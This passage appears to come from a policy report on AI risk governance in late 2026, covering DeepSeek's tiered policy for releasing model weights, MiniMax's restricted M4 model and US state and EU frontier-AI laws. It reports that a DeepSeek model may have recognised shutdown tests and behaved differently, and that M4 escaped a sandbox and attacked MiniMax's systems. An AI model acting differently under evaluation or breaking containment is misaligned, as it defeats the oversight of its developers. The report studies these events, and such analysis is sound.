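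Concordia AI's shutdown result should be read with some caution, because the model often recognized standard tests of this kind and may have behaved differently as a result. The testers also only sent the model requests and read its answers, whereas OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it. If "0813" in the DeepSeek model's name stands for August 13, the evaluation appeared about 15 weeks after that version.

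### How DeepSeek's policy works

A week after the evaluation, on December 3, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. The summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which are nearly the same dangers covered by Concordia AI's tests.

DeepSeek begins by testing what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a fuller account by 刘 (2026), explains why the company separates ability from tendency. A model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that deceives them readily.

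The company then decides separately whether to offer the model through its website and paid online access and whether to release the weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that even after a model is approved for online service, DeepSeek must test it without the safeguards that run on its servers before publishing the weights.

To decide whether to release a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models available only through controlled access, then places it in one of three tiers. TechNode reports that DeepSeek does this separately for each risk area, so a model could be in the second tier for cyberattacks and the first for everything else.

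| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis of "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a written record of a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

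A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If a model fails the assessment, the company can delay the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). They come from management and teams such as security, law and product development, and the company may invite outside experts when necessary. People responsible for launching products will therefore help decide whether a launch is safe. DeepSeek also keeps the record of the safety margin internally, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the margin was wide enough.

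The stricter tiers might not have affected DeepSeek's recent work. Concordia AI found V4 Pro 0813 weaker than the best open-weight model in every area it tested. If DeepSeek had used those comparisons to apply its new policy, the model would have been in L1 in every area, and the company could have published the weights after an ordinary assessment, without asking the committee.

### What happens when the bar moves

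DeepSeek compares each candidate model with the models available at the time, so another company's release can change the candidate's tier. In an invented example, DeepSeek has two models ready, and Model A scores 64 out of 100 for hacking ability while Model B scores 82. Between March and April, one rival publishes a stronger open-weight model and another launches a better closed model.

| Month | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier | Model A (64) | Model B (82) |
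|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60 | 80 | L2 | L3 |
| April | 66 | 85 | L1 | L2 |

DeepSeek's models are as capable in April as in March, but Model A no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, and Model B no longer needs a documented safety margin.

The lighter treatment of Model A is fairly easy to defend, because a criminal can already download something better. Model A could still add to the danger if it were much cheaper to run or easier to retrain. The change for Model B is harder to justify. The new frontier model is closed, so its developer can block requests and ban users. With or without that closed model, releasing Model B's weights would give everyone a model 16 points better than anything they could download before. DeepSeek would still have to analyze the red lines, but it would apply a lower standard of proof because of a product that criminals can't freely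 use.

The red lines can stay fixed, but the analysis that uses them begins only at L2. If a reckless company published a model that crossed one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek could then release a slightly weaker model that also crossed the line, unless the ordinary L1 assessment stopped the release. OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss was safer in this respect because it also used a fixed level of risk.

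A release in L1 can't raise the level of hacking ability at which the committee becomes involved, because the model is weaker than one that people can already download. That level rises when DeepSeek approves a model in a higher tier, or when another company publishes a stronger one. This gives the least cautious capable developer considerable influence over how DeepSeek treats its models. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported in July that Moonshot planned to publish the weights of its K3 model. By November Moonshot had published the stronger K3.1 Pro as well. Under DeepSeek's policy, such releases would raise the level for committee involvement.

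A company with this policy can also wait for other open-weight models to improve. If the best one improves by three points a month, Model A will fall into L1 within two months of March without anyone analyzing its risks. This gives DeepSeek a useful reason not to be the first to publish a new dangerous ability. The policy would become stricter if every developer of open weights adopted it, because the bar could then rise only after someone had completed a red-line analysis.

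DeepSeek's tiers and Anthropic's competitor commitments both depend on what rivals do, but DeepSeek's rules loosen automatically when another company releases a stronger model, even if that company has excellent safeguards.

### MiniMax's restricted model

MiniMax launched M4 around the same day DeepSeek published its policy. MiniMax had signed the Seoul pledge to write a safety framework but had not published one by December 2025. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and planned to offer them separately to a limited number of research institutions in China that meet its requirements.

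MiniMax reported that its M4 model had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks and had found many unknown flaws in widely used software. It also reported that M4 had combined flaws to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and to attack MiniMax's own systems. The company strengthened those systems in response.

Anthropic had similarly restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, but mostly to organizations that could repair the flaws it found. MiniMax chose Chinese research institutions, which may find flaws in products they cannot fix. This arrangement gives foreign software makers no head start on repairs unless the institutions or MiniMax warn them.

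How well the restriction works depends on what MiniMax removed, because anyone who downloads the weights may be able to restore abilities that were only suppressed. An independent test of M4 would be better evidence than Ma's article in the state-run *Global Times*, which presented the restrictions as a sign of Chinese companies' responsibility.

### Why the rules appeared in late 2026

DeepSeek attributes its policy to the rapid growth of AI's abilities. According to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), its summary refers to a growing body of research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm. Chinese models had improved during the year. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a match for models such as Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that an AI must do by itself.

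New capability explains MiniMax's decision best, because the company found specific dangers in its own tests, including attacks on its computers, which gave it a selfish reason to take the problem seriously. The explanation is weaker for DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was less capable than other Chinese models in every dangerous area Concordia AI tested. DeepSeek may have been preparing for a stronger model.

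Imitation of American leaders probably played some part in DeepSeek's policy. 刘 places it in a sequence with OpenAI's November 18 account of its safety measures and Anthropic's November 30 announcement that it would delay training. But DeepSeek could hardly have written a policy and set up a committee in the three days after Anthropic's announcement, and it had already commissioned the outside evaluation. The policy has the general form of an American safety framework, with named risks, tests and conditions for release, though its tiers depend mainly on how a model compares with its rivals, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do. DeepSeek has also influenced OpenAI, which returned to open weights partly because of R1.

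The evidence for the influence of Chinese advisers is more direct. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published. Concordia AI had also just tested DeepSeek's model and had worked with Z.ai on rules for open weights. METR had a similar role in the American frameworks.

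These advisers may also have carried Western ideas to Chinese developers, a route that resembles the professional one DiMaggio and Powell described. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* describes a research event in China at which presenters cited METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and other Western groups as inspiration. It also cites Concordia AI's database, in which Chinese safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 by mid-2026.

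Chinese regulators had created some of the pressure. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) points out that China already had an extensive system of AI assessments, filings, technical standards and government oversight. DeepSeek's committee fits that system. China's 2023 ethics review rules require organizations doing ethically sensitive research in fields such as AI to set up a committee of at least seven people, the same minimum as in DeepSeek's policy.

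The courts have given companies another reason to keep careful records. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, the provider of a software-based generative AI system is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers owe a greater duty of care as their systems become more autonomous. A written risk analysis could help a company show that it had met this duty.

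But the state's other safety work doesn't fully explain what DeepSeek wrote. In July, an institute under China's industry ministry began building a common safety test for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the test's six main subjects as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None obviously covers weapons or cyberattacks, which are central to DeepSeek's policy.

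DeepSeek may also have wanted to prevent stricter regulation. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thought in July that China might decide the most capable models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. A company whose products depend on open weights has good reason to offer officials an alternative to a ban. DeepSeek says its policy is meant to preserve the benefits of open weights while managing the risks, which is consistent with this motive but doesn't prove it.

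Access to foreign markets may also have mattered. In August, MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argued that the United States should require safety tests of Chinese models, as it would of any others. Two weeks later, Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, rejected both a complete ban and ignoring the risks. A Chinese developer that expects such rules benefits from having test results and a release policy ready. DeepSeek's four risk areas also closely match those in the European Union's code of practice, and "systemic risk" is a term from EU law. Concordia AI took part in a European workshop on standards for outside evaluators, so it may have supplied some of this language.

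No foreign customer or government is known to have demanded DeepSeek's policy, though, and MiniMax offered its restricted abilities only within China. Advice from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory is the best-documented influence on the policy's content. Rising AI capability and the prospect of regulation, in China or abroad, probably influenced its timing more than that advice did.

### What would count as following through

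DeepSeek could start by publishing safety results for its next major open-weight model on or before the day of release. SemiAnalysis could repeat its count a year later to see whether other developers had done the same. Results from tests without guardrails would be the most useful, because they describe the model that people download.

A model in L2 or L3 would be a harder test of the policy. 刘 doubts whether companies will enforce their safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests. If DeepSeek delayed or changed an L2 or L3 model because of its red-line analysis, and lost users to a rival as a result, that would be strong evidence that the policy restrains the company. If all its models stayed in L1, DeepSeek could follow every rule without giving up a release.

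Outsiders would also need to know which models DeepSeek used for comparison and how it scored them. Otherwise DeepSeek could avoid the committee by choosing an especially strong open-weight model as its reference, or a test on which its own model did badly. If a rival's release moved a DeepSeek model from L2 to L1 shortly before launch, it would be especially informative to see whether DeepSeek completed the red-line analysis anyway or took the easier route that its policy allows.

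Independent testers could try to recover the restricted abilities from the public version of MiniMax's M4. The company could also report how many institutions received the full version, and whether software makers heard before attackers did about the flaws it found.

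## 2023 to 2026: when laws adopt the leaders' practices

A company can weaken a voluntary safety framework at any time, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. Since August 2025 the European Union has made parts of these frameworks a legal duty for some developers. California followed in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The White House prefers voluntary promises, and in September 2026 six companies signed an accord with it.

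### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model carries such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to comply, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to a framework with risk levels, tests, safeguards and named people in charge. This framework is a more detailed version of those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published.

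Those three companies signed the whole code, as did Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that it does. The Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

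Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, which may explain why Mistral had no public framework by June 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the scope of the duty to report incidents depends on one unclear definition. This uncertainty may be why OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

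### Three state laws

California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, test their models, choose safeguards and protect model weights. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds.

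New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in computing spending, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version dropped the ban and adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The legislature replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But New York gives companies less time to report an incident than California does, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza,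 Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can write further rules.

Illinois followed the same model in SB 315, signed in July 2026, and added a yearly outside audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, including passages the company has removed from its public documents. It must then judge whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. According to Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

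| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |

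Law firms give different start dates for the Illinois law. Cooley (2026) gives January 2028 for the whole law, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. Latham & Watkins' account is probably right, because Carahsoft gives 2027 as the start for incident reports and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives 2028 for frameworks.

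### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight among the commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

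The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Microsoft and Amazon have both published safety frameworks but are not among the six signatories.

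The accord calls for outside auditors a year earlier than Illinois does, but Illinois can fine a company that doesn't hire one. The White House also reviews frontier models under a separate voluntary framework. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to publish that framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

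### What two companies must do in 2027

Two hypothetical American companies each train a new model with more than 10²⁶ operations and release it in all three states and the EU. The first is a leading developer that earned $20 billion in 2026 and signed the White House accord. The second is a newcomer that has raised $2 billion from investors, earned $200 million in 2026 and did not sign.

| Duty in 2027 | Leading developer | Newcomer |
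|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes, in California and New York | No |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes, with summaries of its tests for catastrophic risks | Yes, but only basic facts such as intended uses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the states | Yes | Yes |
| Send California regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally | Yes | No |
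| Register with New York's new office | Yes | No |
| Have an outside auditor | Promised in the accord; required by Illinois from 2028 | No |
| Have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31 | Promised in the accord | No |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks under EU law | Yes | Yes |

California's fines apply only to large developers, so the newcomer could miss a reporting deadline there without risking a fine. The EU treats the two companies much more alike because the AI Act has no revenue threshold for these duties. If the newcomer's revenue passed $500 million during 2027, it would need a framework under state law from January 2028.

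### Foreign developers of open weights

As written, the state laws apply to foreign companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in one of the three states, which means "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer.

A Chinese developer may fall below the computing thresholds. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active at once times the number of tokens, or pieces of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 3 percent of the states' threshold and a third of the EU's. The Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons, but the states' definition depends on computing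 alone.

The first version of New York's law partly addressed this problem. It also covered models trained on a larger model's output if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. California's law has no such rule, and New York seems to have dropped its own when it adopted California's definition of a covered model.

A foreign developer of open weights may also earn less than $500 million because it gives its best product away. Even if it exceeds both thresholds, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from its market, but that doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The law may still influence these companies somewhat, as the European terms in DeepSeek's policy suggest.

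### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and called for technical tests of frontier models, based on the FAA's tests for aircraft. In October *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill by Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's definition of a catastrophic risk uses the same figures.

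Amodei's November essay proposed five elements for a federal law. The first three are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's. The fourth is a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help develop the next one. The fifth would let the government slow frontier AI development by blocking risky training. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to go further, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they had followed the rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

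David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In October he had objected that Anthropic's draft bill treated any model above 10²⁵ operations as frontier. He thought some of its ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Noah, who called it foolish to say that no regulation was needed, also didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026).

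Sacks's objection to the computing threshold has some merit. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, and as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold each year. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would solve most of this problem.

The state laws are poor evidence of capture. If a framework, its tests and a yearly audit cost a company $10 million, that would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion and 1.7 percent for one that earns $600 million. A start-up below the laws' threshold would pay nothing. The rules could therefore raise rivals' costs, but mainly those of large companies that had done less safety work than Anthropic, which had to change little because it already had a framework.

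The leading developers also disagreed about these laws, and most did not want them, even if the laws favored them. By Amodei's account, Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and had concluded that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat companies that joined the EU's code or a federal agreement as complying with state rules. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

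OpenAI's 2026 federal proposal raises a different concern about capture. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal described how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how anyone would measure risk or set thresholds. A company could gain a lot from a federal law that replaces clear state duties with vague ones.

Amodei's November proposals would restrain Anthropic as well as its rivals. The 60 to 90-day wait would bind the companies with the strongest models first, and a Chinese follower four months behind might make up two or three of those months. It would be odd for a company trying to keep newcomers out to request this. But a law that slowed every American leader equally could also protect whichever company was ahead when it passed, and Anthropic was one of the leaders. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026)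 reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside the company. Some critics wanted much more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

### The companies that the exemptions leave out

A start-up's small revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. If Nvidia's H100 chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 40 percent of capacity, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Investors can fund such a run long before a company has customers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. New York's original test, based on spending, would have been more likely to cover such a company than the revenue test that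 replaced it.

The exemption may also cover the firms with the fewest other reasons to be careful. A company that publishes its model weights for free may have no demanding customers and too little revenue to reach the threshold. Because the least careful firm can contribute most of the risk, exempting even one or two such companies could affect total risk more than adding another rule for Anthropic or Google.

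Lawmakers could reduce this risk without burdening ordinary start-ups by requiring a framework from any company that earns more than $500 million or has spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Such a rule would still miss a foreign developer that trains a capable model cheaply, unless the law also used test results to decide which models it covers.

### Whether the law spreads the practice or freezes it

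The state laws have spread the leaders' practice in one respect, by requiring large developers to have a framework. Developers must also follow their own frameworks. In Illinois, a developer must publish any important change to its framework within 30 days and justify it (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), which should make quiet revisions rarer. California has a similar rule. DLA Piper (2026) describes the state laws as an emerging national standard for openness about the most advanced models.

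The laws' requirements are much weaker than the leaders' strongest promises. None of the three states requires a company to stop development when its safeguards are not ready, although most of the twelve companies' own frameworks set conditions for doing so. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it could therefore drop its promise to pause without changing its obligations under California law. The laws may discourage firm promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vague one.

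Illinois's audit requirement shows that the standard can still rise. It goes beyond what most companies had promised, although G42 committed in 2025 to a yearly outside audit. But the auditor will mainly check whether a company follows rules it wrote itself, which was also the weakness of Responsible Care's audits.

So far the law has set a low minimum and left companies and states free to exceed it. A federal law that overrode the states could turn that minimum into a maximum. The White House proposed overriding state AI laws in its 2026 policy framework, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already directed federal agencies to challenge some of those laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and may pass stricter rules, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules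 as Democrats eye oversight*, says President Trump may respond coldly. If Congress instead adopted California's rules nationwide and barred states from adding to them, Illinois would lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.
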